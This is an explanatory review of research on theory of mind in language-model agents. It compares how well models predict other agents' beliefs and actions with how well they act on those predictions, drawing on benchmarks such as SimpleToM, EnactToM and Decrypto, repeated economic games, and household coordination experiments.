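(In the Prisoner's Dilemma against such a partner, Riemer and colleagues report a regret of 4.79 per round. With their payoffs, no strategy can lose more than about 3 points per round against standard tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. So the partner must have followed a different rule, or the figure is wrong.)

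### What does the gap measure?

The size of the gap depends on how researchers ask for the prediction. The older models in the table above read a list of past rounds followed by the next line, cut off just before the partner's move. After dozens of lines that end in Rock, any language model can easily complete another without thinking about the partner.

When Riemer and colleagues asked Mixtral the same thing as a question, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. When it also had to reason first, its accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as guessing among three moves. In that version the gap reversed, since acting on those predictions would have lost Mixtral 1.00 point per round, while its actual play lost 0.65. Mixtral's high literal score may therefore reflect its ability to continue a list more than its grasp of the other player.

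The functional measure has the opposite problem, because an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to its partner. Riemer and colleagues tested this by telling Llama 3 70B its partner's next move, which removed the need for theory of mind. The model still lost 0.24 points per round, three times as much as the counting program, which had to work out the partner's move itself. The moves had arbitrary names such as J and F, so the model had to look up the best reply in the rules. Riemer and colleagues attribute the losses to difficulty reasoning over long prompts.

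A partner that repeats one move has no beliefs worth tracking, either. Riemer and colleagues accept this consequence of their definitions. They care about what an agent can do, whether or not it explicitly models its partner's mind. But on their definition, a program that counts moves has better functional theory of mind than any of the older models, which is not what most psychologists mean by the term.

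Riemer and colleagues anticipate the game-theoretic objection that no opponent can exploit an agent that mixes its three moves evenly. They reply that even play is sensible against a perfect opponent but wasteful against the imperfect partners that language models usually deal with. They concede that prediction is enough for a system that only advises people. But if an agent acts on its own, a benchmark that tests only prediction will overestimate it, whatever the reason it fails to act on its predictions. This holds despite the objections above, even if the gap between predicting and acting isn't specific to reasoning about other minds.

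The meaning of "functional theory of mind" has already begun to change. *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark built on the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind, counts forecasting how a dialogue will continue as functional. Under the original definitions, predicting what someone else will do is literal theory of mind, however hard the prediction is.

### Knowing, predicting and judging

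Models can also fail to use what they know within a written test. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote stories of two sentences. In one of them, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

- **Mental state:** Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
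- **Judgement:** Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

The stories avoid words such as "see", "notice" and "believe", so a model has to infer that nobody can look inside a closed can. The 1,147 stories cover ten kinds of everyday situation, including second-hand sales, medical products and locked phones. Language models wrote 3,600 candidates, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that all three human checkers considered valid. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

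| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The first three models are older and answer directly, and the last three are reasoning models. GPT-5, which Gu and colleagues added in a later version, almost always recognised that Mary didn't know about the mould, but in about a third of the stories it predicted that the character would act as if they knew. O1-preview, from 2024, beat GPT-5 on both of the harder questions, so newer models weren't consistently better.

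A score of 10% on judgements can't come from confusion, which would produce about 50%. The models consistently judged it unreasonable for Mary to buy the mouldy chips, as though she knew about the mould.

The near-perfect scores on mental states may overstate what the models understand. The main character is unaware in every story, so the right answer to the first question is always "no", while the right judgement is always that the action was reasonable. A model that tended to answer "no" to everything would score very well on mental states and very badly on judgements without inferring anything about what Mary knows. Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on mental states, while the larger 3B version scored only 62.1%. This suggests that such habits affect the scores, since the smaller model is unlikely to understand people better.

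Stories in which the character does know about the problem would reveal this kind of bias. The behaviour question is less vulnerable to it because it offers a choice between two actions. The gap between 98.5% and 64.4% for GPT-5 is still large.

This gap differs from the one Riemer and colleagues describe. The models in SimpleToM have no partner and never act. They only predict and judge someone else's behaviour, and both tasks test literal theory of mind. The results show that literal theory of mind isn't a single ability, because a model can identify someone's belief correctly and still mispredict the action that follows from it.

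### Reminding a model of its own answer

Gu and colleagues tried to close the gap with different prompts. Asking the models to think step by step helped GPT-4o and Claude somewhat on behaviour, but all three models they tested still scored below 40% on judgements.

In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. When asked what the neighbour would do, GPT-4o reasoned through the danger in several steps and wrongly concluded that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control. Its reasoning left out whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

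A reminder worked much better. Gu and colleagues repeated the first question in the prompt along with the answer the model had given.

| Model | Behaviour, without → with reminder | Judgement, without → with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5% → 82.8% | 15.3% → 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.2% → 89.5% | 10.0% → 25.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0% → 96.9% | 24.9% → 84.1% |

The reminder contains only information that the model could produce itself. Claude's problem was therefore mostly that it didn't produce the information about Mary's knowledge when the question was about something else. For the other two models, the reminder largely fixed the predictions but not the judgements, so something else must also be missing.

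Van Duijn and colleagues list three possible reasons for such a gap. A model may lack the ability, may have it but not use it unprompted, or may represent the other's belief without connecting it to its choice of action. They suspect that models use what they know about beliefs mainly when a text looks like a theory-of-mind problem. The reminder fits this idea, as do Rocca's word games, where some agents did better when prompted to think about who knew what.

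Riemer's games fit this explanation less well. Mixtral still played badly when its prompt included its own prediction of the partner's move. It predicted 92.0% of the moves correctly but lost 0.64 points per round, compared with 0.54 without the prediction in its prompt. So a reminder can help a model that overlooks a belief, but it isn't enough for a model that can't work out the best reply to a known move.

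People aren't perfectly consistent either. Li and colleagues cite research showing that children can reason about second-order beliefs at age five, yet adults often fail to use this ability in conversation. But Gu and colleagues found that people were more consistent than models across the three kinds of question. A fair version of Riemer's claim is therefore that both people and language models have this gap, but it is larger in the models.

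### Newer models in a shared household

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between acting on others' beliefs and reporting them. Teams of mostly two or three agents carry out tasks in a simulated 3D house. Each agent can enter only certain rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach it. A team passes a task if everything in the house ends up as required. After each task, the agents also answer questions about what others know, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in.

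This design avoids some of the problems with Riemer's games. Juneja and colleagues kept a task only if agents could solve it when they all had all the private information, so agents shouldn't fail because they can't find the kitchen or open a fridge. They tested seven models on standard and hard sets of tasks. The table shows average success per attempt for four of the models and the average across all seven.

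| Model | Standard: acting | Standard: reporting | Hard: acting | Hard: reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| All seven | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise the hard set, where models answered 45.0% of the questions correctly but scored 0.0% on tasks. The 45.0% is an average over single attempts, while the 0.0% counts only tasks that a model solved in all three attempts. Averaged over single attempts, the task score is 5.2%, which is still far below 45.0%.

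On the standard set, there is no gap on average. Both Gemini models were better at acting than at reporting, and GPT-5.4 was equally good at both. The hard set looks different partly because of how its tasks were made. An AI agent wrote new tasks using older ones as examples, and for the hard set, 90% of these examples were tasks that current models had failed (80% for the standard set). This favours new tasks that models fail, but it doesn't make the questions about beliefs harder. Those questions were in fact much easier on the hard set, and Gemini Pro's score on them more than doubled. A set of tasks selected for failures in acting will show a gap between acting and reporting even if models have no general weakness of this kind.

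The published percentages are also less precise than one might expect from a benchmark of 300 tasks, because they correspond to 40 tasks per set. For three of the seven models, some attempts are missing because of technical problems, and Juneja and colleagues counted the missing attempts as failures.

It is also unclear how much reasoning about other minds the tasks require. Juneja and colleagues describe goals with nested statements of the form *K*ₐ(*φ*), meaning that agent *a* knows *φ*. A goal has depth one if Bob must know that the bowl is on the table, and depth two if Carol must know that Bob knows this, written *K*_Carol(*K*_Bob(*φ*)). By their account, a depth-one goal only requires agents to notice and fill a gap in their own information, and 37% of the benchmark's tasks have this depth.

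Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and traced 37 to problems with who knew what. In seven cases, an agent held back a fact until its partner had already acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent completed a physical action without making sure that the teammate who needed to know about it had found out. In one game, the only agent that knew which table to use wrote to a teammate it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to the one it could.

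Functional theory of mind should prevent mistakes like these, although bad planning could also cause some of them. The full-information check doesn't test whether an agent can manage a small message budget, because no agent needs to send messages when every agent has all the information.

The program also asks its questions at the end of the game, when an agent has read all its messages and seen how its partners behaved. By then, the agent may know that its partner was looking for the cabinet, even if it didn't know this early enough to send a helpful message. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by asking their questions after each action. Doing the same in tasks chosen without regard to whether models fail at them would show whether an agent can know what information its partner lacks and still not share it.

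## Does predicting a partner help agents work together?

An agent that can predict what its partner will do doesn't always use that prediction when it acts. One remedy is to make the agent predict its partner's action before choosing its own. This clearly improved teamwork in some games but made it worse in a household simulation with 1,000 tasks.

### A partner who takes turns

The best-known success comes from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), which used the Battle of the Sexes, also called Bach or Stravinsky. In each of ten rounds, two players choose football or ballet. If both choose football, player 1 earns 10 points and player 2 earns 7. If both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither earns anything.

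People often solve this game by taking turns. Akata and colleagues therefore wrote a simple program that alternates between the two options, starting with the one its partner prefers. GPT-4, a model from 2023, played against it as player 1 and chose football in every round. Yet when Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, and when it only watched the same game, it was right from round 3. GPT-4 could predict its partner but didn't adapt to it, which is another example of the gap between literal and functional theory of mind.

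They then had GPT-4 predict the other player's move and choose its own in light of that prediction. The published rates imply these sequences (F is football, B is ballet):

| | Rounds 1–10 | Matches | GPT-4's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program | F B F B F B F B F B | – | – |
| GPT-4 | F F F F F F F F F F | 5 | 50 |
| GPT-4, predicting first | F F F F F B F B F B | 8 | 71 |

The result is less consistent than this table suggests. When the roles were reversed, predicting first lowered matches from five to three. Akata and colleagues don't discuss this drop. The figures for each pairing also appear to come from a single ten-round game.

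Predicting its partner's choice first also seems to make an agent give way to the partner's preference. When the predicting version played as player 1 against ordinary GPT-4, the two chose the same option in nine rounds, but the predicting version chose the option it preferred only once. If that was the round in which they failed to match, it earned 63 points and its partner earned 90.

An experiment with 195 people provides stronger evidence. Each person played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma against either ordinary GPT-4 or the predicting version. In the Battle of the Sexes, people matched the predicting version's choices more often than ordinary GPT-4's and scored more points with it (*p* < 0.001). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting earns more whatever the other player does, their scores hardly differed between the two versions. People were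 also more likely to mistake the predicting version for a human.

The same kind of prompt doesn't work for every model, as Riemer and colleagues found with Mixtral.

An agent can also check its predictions before relying on them. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that writes several guesses about another player's strategy in plain language. One guess might be that the player always goes for the same resource. The agent compares each guess's prediction with what the player does next, gives more weight to the guesses that were right, and revises its guesses as the game goes on. It bases its plans on the guesses that have proved accurate.

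Cross and colleagues tested this agent in Melting Pot, a collection of competitive, cooperative and mixed games for two or more players. The agent did significantly better than earlier language-model agents and agents trained by reinforcement learning. Comparisons with simpler versions showed that evaluating and refining the guesses, not just making them, mattered for success in complex games.

### When both drivers think alike

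An agent can make a sensible prediction about its partner and still fail to coordinate with it. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two cars driving towards each other on a narrow road. If both drivers swerve to the same side of the road, they collide.

Mu and colleagues explain such failures by how many steps ahead each agent reasons, which they call its order and which is easier to think of as depth. An agent of depth 0 treats its partner as part of the surroundings. An agent of depth 1 assumes that its partner has depth 0, works out what that partner would do, and picks the best reply. In general, an agent of depth *k* assumes that its partner has depth *k* − 1 and chooses

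*a*⁽ᵏ⁾ = argmaxₐ *Q*(*s*, *â*⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, *a*)

Here *s* is the situation, *â*⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ is the move a partner of depth *k* − 1 would make, and *Q* is the expected joint reward from the two moves. Two agents are aligned if their depths differ by exactly one, because the deeper agent then correctly assumes its partner's depth.

Suppose the road has a north lane and a south lane, and both cars are in the north lane. The drivers can't signal, and each has to decide whether to change lanes.

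| Driver's depth | Where it expects the other car to be | Lane it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | north, because that is where the car is now | south |
| 1 | south, because a depth-0 driver would change lanes | north |
| 2 | north, because a depth-1 driver would stay | south |

A depth-1 driver safely passes either a depth-0 or a depth-2 driver. Two depth-1 drivers both stay in the north lane, each waiting for the other to move. Each has reasoned one step too few, since the right reply to a depth-1 driver is to move south, as a depth-2 driver would. A depth-2 driver reasons one step too many when it faces a depth-0 driver. It moves south because it expects the other car to stay, and meets that car there.

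With only two lanes, though, the exact depth matters less than whether it is odd or even. A depth-3 driver would stay in the north lane and pass a depth-0 driver safely, even though their depths aren't aligned. The drivers only need exactly one of them to move. Mu and colleagues stop at depth 2, so a game like this can't distinguish their explanation from the simpler one.

### Estimating how far the partner thinks

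An agent usually doesn't know its partner's depth, so Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that estimates it. Before each move, this agent predicts what partners of depth 0, 1 and 2 would do. It picks one of these predictions and chooses its own move in response. After seeing the partner's actual move, it records which predictions were wrong.

They tried two ways of picking a depth. Follow the Leader always uses the depth with the fewest errors so far. Hedge gives each depth a weight, multiplies the weight by 1/*e* (about 0.37) after every error, and draws a depth at random in proportion to the weights. Depths 0, 1 and 2 start at 33% each. If the partner is a depth-1 driver, the predictions for depths 0 and 2 are wrong in the first round, and the probabilities become 21%, 58% and 21%. After the second round, they are 11%, 79% and 11%.

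Mu and colleagues tested agents running on Llama 3.3 70B in four tasks, with 30 repetitions each. In the choice game, which lasts 15 rounds, two agents earn 5 points each time they pick different options. In the two grid games, each agent must reach its own goal without blocking the other, and in the narrower grid one of them must first step away from its goal. The fourth task is Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen to make and deliver soup. The last two columns show pairs of adaptive agents.

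| Task | Misaligned depths | Aligned depths | Two Hedge agents | Two Follow the Leader agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice game (points out of 75) | 0 | 75 | 68 | 0 |
| First grid (steps, limit 30) | 23–30 | 6 | 8 | 21 |
| Narrow grid (steps, limit 30) | 30 | 7–8 | 9 | 27 |
| Overcooked (steps, limit 100) | 84–100 | 44–51 | 51 | 51 |

(The figures for the choice game come from the version in which agents see only their partner's last move.)

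With a partner of fixed depth, both adaptive agents did almost as well as an aligned one. In the choice game, Follow the Leader scored 75 points with partners of depth 0 or 2 and 70 with partners of depth 1. It lost one round, worth 5 points, with depth-1 partners because it starts by assuming depth 0.

Two Follow the Leader agents never score in the choice game because they keep changing their predictions at the same time. Both first predict that the other has depth 0 and will switch, so both stay. Since neither switched, both then predict that the other has depth 1 and will stay, so both switch. This second prediction is also wrong. All three depths now have one error each, and the cycle starts again. Two Hedge agents break the cycle because their random draws eventually lead them to act differently, just as a higher temperature helped the identical agents in Riedl's guessing game.

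Aligned depth matters so much here partly because Mu and colleagues designed tasks in which agents that behave alike get in each other's way. They started every choice game from a failed round and made the kitchen fully symmetrical. In the choice game, a rule that player 1 switches and player 2 stays would have worked just as well, and neither agent would have needed to estimate its partner's depth.

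The advantage shrank when Mu and colleagues added a third option to the choice game and raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. Some misaligned pairs scored as many as 66 points. One aligned pair, with depths 1 and 2, scored only 46.5, less than the 50 points that two agents choosing at random would average. Mu and colleagues suggest that alignment matters less when several replies are equally good and agents are less consistent. This is plausible, but they changed both at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

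### Tidying a house without talking

The value of predicting a partner is easy to see in games with two options. A partner has many more possible actions in a house full of objects, and an agent can often do useful work regardless of what its partner does.

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues tested prediction in such a setting in *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (October 2026). A robot and a simulated human work together on household tasks, such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. The same language model controls both. The agents know the rooms and furniture from the start but have to find the objects, and they can't exchange messages. Only the simulated human can clean things, fill or pour from containers, and switch devices on or off.

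Earlier tests of partner modelling, including the one by Cross and colleagues, had kept what the agent could observe fixed. Szlatincsán and colleagues varied it, switching three factors on or off separately:

- Seeing the partner's state: when the agents are in the same room, each reads what the other is visibly doing, such as picking up an apple. It also receives what the partner can currently see. When they are in different rooms, it learns only that the partner is elsewhere.
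- Sharing object knowledge: when the agents are in the same room, the program merges what they know about the objects, without marking who found what.
- Predicting: before each choice, the agent reasons about both agents' next actions and names its partner's.

This gives eight versions of the experiment. Four models attempted all 1,000 tasks in each version. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without and with prediction.

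| What the agents share | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.9 → 55.0 | 76.0 → 72.9 | 80.4 → 76.0 | 82.3 → 75.2 |
| Object knowledge | 54.3 → 56.2 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 82.2 → 75.6 |
| Partner's state | 58.8 → 56.6 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Both | 62.3 → 57.2 | 77.5 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

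Prediction lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. A split at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 experiments if prediction had no effect and the comparisons were independent, but they involve the same tasks and only four models. Szlatincsán and colleagues also ran each version only once. Still, averaged over the four rows, success fell for every model, from 2.8 points for the smaller Llama to 5.3 for DeepSeek, which is more than chance variation between runs would easily explain.

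The two kinds of shared information helped more. Seeing the partner's state reduced every model's share of unnecessary rearrangements (Gemini's fell from 44% to 33%). Sharing object knowledge barely changed success for the three stronger models, but Gemini and DeepSeek finished about a quarter faster with it.

Object knowledge alone hurt the smaller Llama's performance. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't infer why new objects kept appearing in its records or whether its partner was already dealing with them. This was also the only case in which prediction raised success, perhaps because it made the model connect those objects with its partner, but the gain of 1.9 points is small enough to be chance.

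To explain why prediction does harm elsewhere, Szlatincsán and colleagues propose that agents commit too early. An agent that expects its partner to fetch the last plate leaves it alone, and if the prediction is wrong, nobody fetches it. In 11 of the 16 comparisons, agents with prediction did less unnecessary rearranging, which fits this explanation. They got in each other's way less but left more work undone. The experiment doesn't test the explanation directly, because the researchers didn't vary the accuracy of the predictions while keeping everything else the same.

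### Talking about a partner

Agents instructed to predict their partner mentioned that partner in 55% to 100% of their decisions, compared with 10% to 53% without the instruction. However, they completed fewer tasks.

Such mentions might still be informative when unprompted. With no shared information and no prediction, the robot mentioned its partner in 10% of decisions with the smaller Llama, 13% with the larger Llama, 30% with Gemini and 39% with DeepSeek. The models rank in the same order by success rate. But the two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, and more capable models may both do better at the tasks and write more about their partners.

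Mentioning a partner in its reasoning doesn't show that an agent understands that partner. Szlatincsán and colleagues counted a mention whenever the reasoning for a decision contained a phrase such as "other agent". When asked to predict its partner's actions, DeepSeek mentioned the partner in nearly every decision. Yet with no shared information, its robot predicted the right type of action only 28% of the time, less often than the robot controlled by the smaller Llama. Researchers who count such mentions may therefore be measuring how well a model follows the prompt.

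### Anticipating an action or recognising it

Even the 28% comes from a lenient score. The two agents make decisions at different times, so when one predicts, the other is usually in the middle of an action. Szlatincsán and colleagues therefore scored every prediction twice. The lenient score accepts the partner's current or next action, and the strict score accepts only the next one.

Suppose an agent sees its partner carrying a cup to a table, where the partner will put it down. If the agent predicts that the partner will go to the table, the prediction is correct under the lenient score but not the strict one, because the partner is already on its way. The prediction that the partner will put the cup on the table is correct under both.

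With strict scoring, accuracy in predicting the partner's type of action fell by more than a third on average. The larger Llama's best results dropped from about 56% to about 35%, and its benefit from seeing the partner's state fell from 14 percentage points to about 7. Many of the predictions that had previously counted as correct only described what the partner was already doing.

In a control experiment, Szlatincsán and colleagues gave the two Llama models permanent knowledge of every object's location. Seeing the partner's state still raised the larger model's lenient accuracy by 7 to 9 points, but its strict accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. Even with this knowledge, both models mispredicted the type of the partner's next action more than half the time.

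An agent with a low strict score can still be a good teammate. It can often avoid picking up the same cup as its partner just by noticing that the partner is already reaching for it. So good teamwork isn't evidence of anticipation, let alone of reasoning about beliefs. Szlatincsán and colleagues never asked the agents about beliefs and don't claim to have measured theory of mind itself.

### Representing a partner without words

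A written prediction usually names one action, even when several are likely. In *TOM2VEC* (October 2026), Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues trained a model to represent its partner in numbers instead. As a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers, called hidden states, that carry information about what it has read and written so far. The researchers argue that such a list can represent several possibilities at once.

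They trained Qwen3-8B with a copy of itself as the partner. The partner writes out its reasoning, and the program takes ten hidden states from it, one at the start, one at the end and eight in between. The agent being trained doesn't see this reasoning. It has to produce ten lists of its own from what it knows, and training makes them more similar to the partner's by reducing

*L* = 1 − (1/10) Σₖ cos(*ẑ*ₖ, *z*ₖ)

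Here *ẑ*ₖ is the agent's *k*th list, *z*ₖ is the partner's, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The training doesn't reward the agent for its score in the game. During play, the agent first produces the ten lists, then reasons and acts based on them.

The table shows average scores in three Overcooked kitchens, with 30 games in each.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Average score |
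|---|---|
| Untrained | 94.7 |
| Prompted to reason about its partner | 96.4 |
| Trained to describe its partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 |
| Mu's adaptive method | 98.9 |
| ToM2Vec | 106.7 |
| Told its partner's actual next action and intention | 117.7 |

Prompting the model to predict its partner added less than 2 points, and in one kitchen it lowered the score. Knowing the partner's real plans added 23 points. So information about a partner can be very useful in this game, but asking for a prediction provides little of it. ToM2Vec gained about half as much as the real plans did. It also did better than training in words, so the extra training alone doesn't explain its lead.

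The improvement carried over to partners that the model had not encountered in training. Replacing untrained Qwen with the trained model raised scores by 17 points on average when the partner was GPT-5.4, and by 8 points when it was the much smaller Gemma 4.

The other results are weaker. In a negotiation game, the share of talks that ended in a deal rose from 62% to 71%. Sivakumaran and colleagues call this a significant improvement over all the alternatives, but according to their appendix, none of the five comparisons was significant. In a version of the Sally-Anne test with ingredients hidden in cupboards, accuracy rose from 74% to 88%. The untrained model also reached 88% by majority vote over three attempts, so this gain doesn't require a special representation of the partner.

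ToM2Vec improved the agent's answers to questions about its partner during ordinary play. Each question had six options and asked about the partner's goal, its next action, or what it thought the agent was trying to do. Accuracy on the third type rose from 42% to 52%, but was 40% when the agent was instead prompted to think about its partner. The correct answers came partly from asking the partner, a language model that may not describe its own aims accurately.

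### Why the results conflict

Part of the explanation is that acting on a prediction helps only if the prediction is accurate enough. In the Battle of the Sexes, an agent that always chooses its favourite option earns an average of 5 points per round against the alternating program. An agent that always follows its prediction earns 10 or 7 points when the prediction is right and nothing when it is wrong. If it is right with probability *p*, it averages about 8.5*p* points per round, so following the prediction is better when *p* is above 5/8.5, or about 59%. GPT-4's accuracy was well above this threshold once it had recognised the pattern.

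The household tasks have no such simple threshold, but predictions there were much less reliable. Even with lenient scoring, agents correctly predicted both the type of action and everything it involved in only 13% to 34% of cases. An agent that expects its partner to move a plate also needs to know which plate. The stronger models completed about 80% of the tasks without predicting, so wrong predictions could cause failures in many tasks they would otherwise have completed.

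If inaccurate predictions cause the harm, better information about the partner should reduce it, as it did for DeepSeek. As the agents shared more, the robot's accuracy at predicting the type of action rose from 28% to 49%, and the loss from predicting fell from 7.1 points to 2.4. Complete knowledge of the objects also reduced the loss for the larger Llama, to between 0.6 and 1.6 points. But inaccuracy doesn't explain all of the harm. With only partial knowledge of the objects, the larger Llama still lost 3.1 to 4.7 points from predicting, even though its accuracy rose from 39% to 56% as the agents shared more. The smaller Llama lost up to 6.2 points even with complete knowledge.

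Information about the partner can also make an explicit prediction unnecessary. A household agent that reads that its partner is picking up the apple can leave the apple alone without predicting the partner's next move. But the alternating program's next move isn't in the prompt, so an agent has to infer it from the pattern of past rounds. Prediction should therefore help most when a partner's past behaviour reveals its next move but its current behaviour doesn't.

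The prompt is another possible cause. In the household study, the instruction to predict came with a list of everything the partner could do, which made the prompt longer. The models were also limited to 250 tokens of reasoning per decision, with or without prediction. When predicting, they had to reason about the partner, name its action and choose their own within that limit, so they may have had less room to plan their own work. ToM2Vec's ten lists take up far less space than a written prediction and add only about 10% to the time per decision, which may be one reason it did better.

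Two more versions of the household study could separate these explanations. In one, agents would predict something irrelevant, such as which room will be empty next, with a prompt of the same length. If success fell just as much, the extra load would explain the drop. In the other, the program would tell agents their partner's real next action, as Sivakumaran and colleagues did in Overcooked. If success then rose, wrong predictions would be the more likely cause.

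How well agents coordinate also depends on the model. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), which also used the repeated Battle of the Sexes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents coordinated almost perfectly by the end, GPT-4o agents did so moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B agents remained largely uncoordinated. An instruction to predict the partner that helps a model that doesn't adapt on its own will add little for one that already does.

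The effect of predicting a partner can also depend on the combination of task and model. Mu's adaptive method halved the time needed in a symmetrical kitchen with Llama 3.3 70B, but added only 4 points for Qwen3-8B in three standard kitchens. Riedl's theory-of-mind prompt didn't clearly raise success in the guessing game, where agents can't see what any individual partner does. The household study didn't use any of the strongest models available in 2026. A stronger model might predict its partner more accurately, but it might also need the instruction less.

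## Can agents reason about players who hide what they know?

Szlatincsán's household agents couldn't exchange messages, but they had no reason to mislead each other. Some players in the game Werewolf do have a reason. A few players are secretly werewolves, who kill someone every night, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out during the day. One villager, the seer, secretly learns another player's role each night.

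A seer that finds a werewolf can help the village by announcing it, but this also shows the werewolves whom to kill next. The villagers also have to consider that a werewolf could make the same announcement. So a good player has to track what the others know, what they want everyone to believe, and what its own words reveal.

### A hint for only one listener

Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, reduced this problem to a few words by turning the board game Decrypto into a test for language models. Alice and Bob are a team and share four numbered keywords, which Eve doesn't know. Each round goes like this:

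1. Alice draws a code of three different digits from 1 to 4.
2. She gives one public hint for each digit, which must relate to the meaning of that keyword.
3. Bob and Eve separately guess the code.
4. Everyone learns the code and both guesses.

The team loses when Bob has guessed wrong twice or Eve has guessed right twice. It wins by surviving eight rounds.

Suppose the keywords are 1 *star*, 2 *jazz*, 3 *thunder* and 4 *plane*, and the code is 4-1-3. Alice's hints are "two", "clone" and "AC/DC". A geometric plane has two dimensions, programmers can star or clone a project on GitHub, and AC/DC recorded "Thunderstruck". Bob can work this out because he knows the keywords, while Eve knows only the hints from earlier rounds. But if the earlier hints for digit 3 were "lightning" and "Zeus", then "storm" would give the digit away to Eve, though she has never seen the word "thunder".

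Bob also has to think about Eve. In a simplified model, Lupu and colleagues show that he should weight each possible code *m* by

*P*(*m*) ∝ *L*(*m*)^(*λβ*) × (1 − *E*(*m*))^(*λε*)

Here *L* is how well the hints fit the code when read literally, and *E* is the probability that Eve would guess that code from them. The exponents depend on how reliably Alice picks good hints (*λ*) and how much a misunderstanding (*β*) or an interception (*ε*) would hurt. Suppose two codes fit equally well, both exponents are 1, and Eve would guess the first code with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.1. Their relative weights are 0.2 and 0.9, so Bob should put 82% on the second, because Alice would have avoided hints that lead Eve to the right code. Bob therefore needs a second-order belief about what Alice expects Eve to guess.

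### People, models and word lists

For comparison, Lupu and colleagues wrote simple programs that use word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that related words are close together. As Alice, the program picks one of the 16 or so words closest to the keyword. As Bob, it matches each hint to the closest keyword. Teams of these programs beat teams of each language model in the comparison, including GPT-4o.

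The programs do well because both partners measure similarity in much the same way, but they fail completely with a human partner. Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which two people played against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve, then replayed the games with other players as Bob.

| Bob | Misunderstandings in ten games | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 11 | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.7 | 17% |
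| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% |
| Either word-similarity program | 20 | 0% |

(The figures for models are averages over three runs, and 20 is the maximum.)

The replays put the models at a disadvantage because the human Alice had chosen her hints for a particular human partner and couldn't adapt them when a model misunderstood. There were also only ten games, so a single game changes the win rate by ten percentage points. Still, all of these models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, misunderstood people more often than another person did.

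Extra training on theory-of-mind stories from ExploreToM didn't improve Llama 3.1 8B's play, though the stories had raised accuracy on written tests. The trained version intercepted fewer codes than the original (4.0 against 6.3) and did no better as Bob.

When models played all three roles, Eve won most games, because the models were much better at intercepting hints than at giving them. Lupu and colleagues therefore consider win rates uninformative and prefer game length, which shows how long Alice kept her hints neither too obscure nor too obvious.

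### Psychology tests inside the game

In the Smarties test, a child sees a box of sweets, opens it and finds pencils. The experimenter then asks what the child had thought was inside, and what another child would think. Young children often say "pencils".

Lupu and colleagues replaced the box with Decrypto's past hints and the pencils with the real keywords. They first asked Eve to guess the keywords. In separate prompts, they revealed the keywords and asked what she had thought they were, or what a second interceptor would think they were. Most models did well under lenient scoring, which accepted any answer other than the real keywords. Strict scoring required the answer to match Eve's first guess, and no model managed this more than 10% of the time. But the prompts were independent, so a model that understood false beliefs could still fail, because it had no record of the first guess and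 had to reproduce four words it might have chosen.

The other test is based on Piaget's experiments on whether children can describe a scene from someone else's position. After Alice gives her hints, she has to predict Eve's guess. Every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that Eve would guess the code correctly in nearly every round, but she guessed it only about 52% of the time. Lupu and colleagues conclude that the models, including the reasoning models Claude 3.7 and o1, treat Eve as if she had information that only Alice has.

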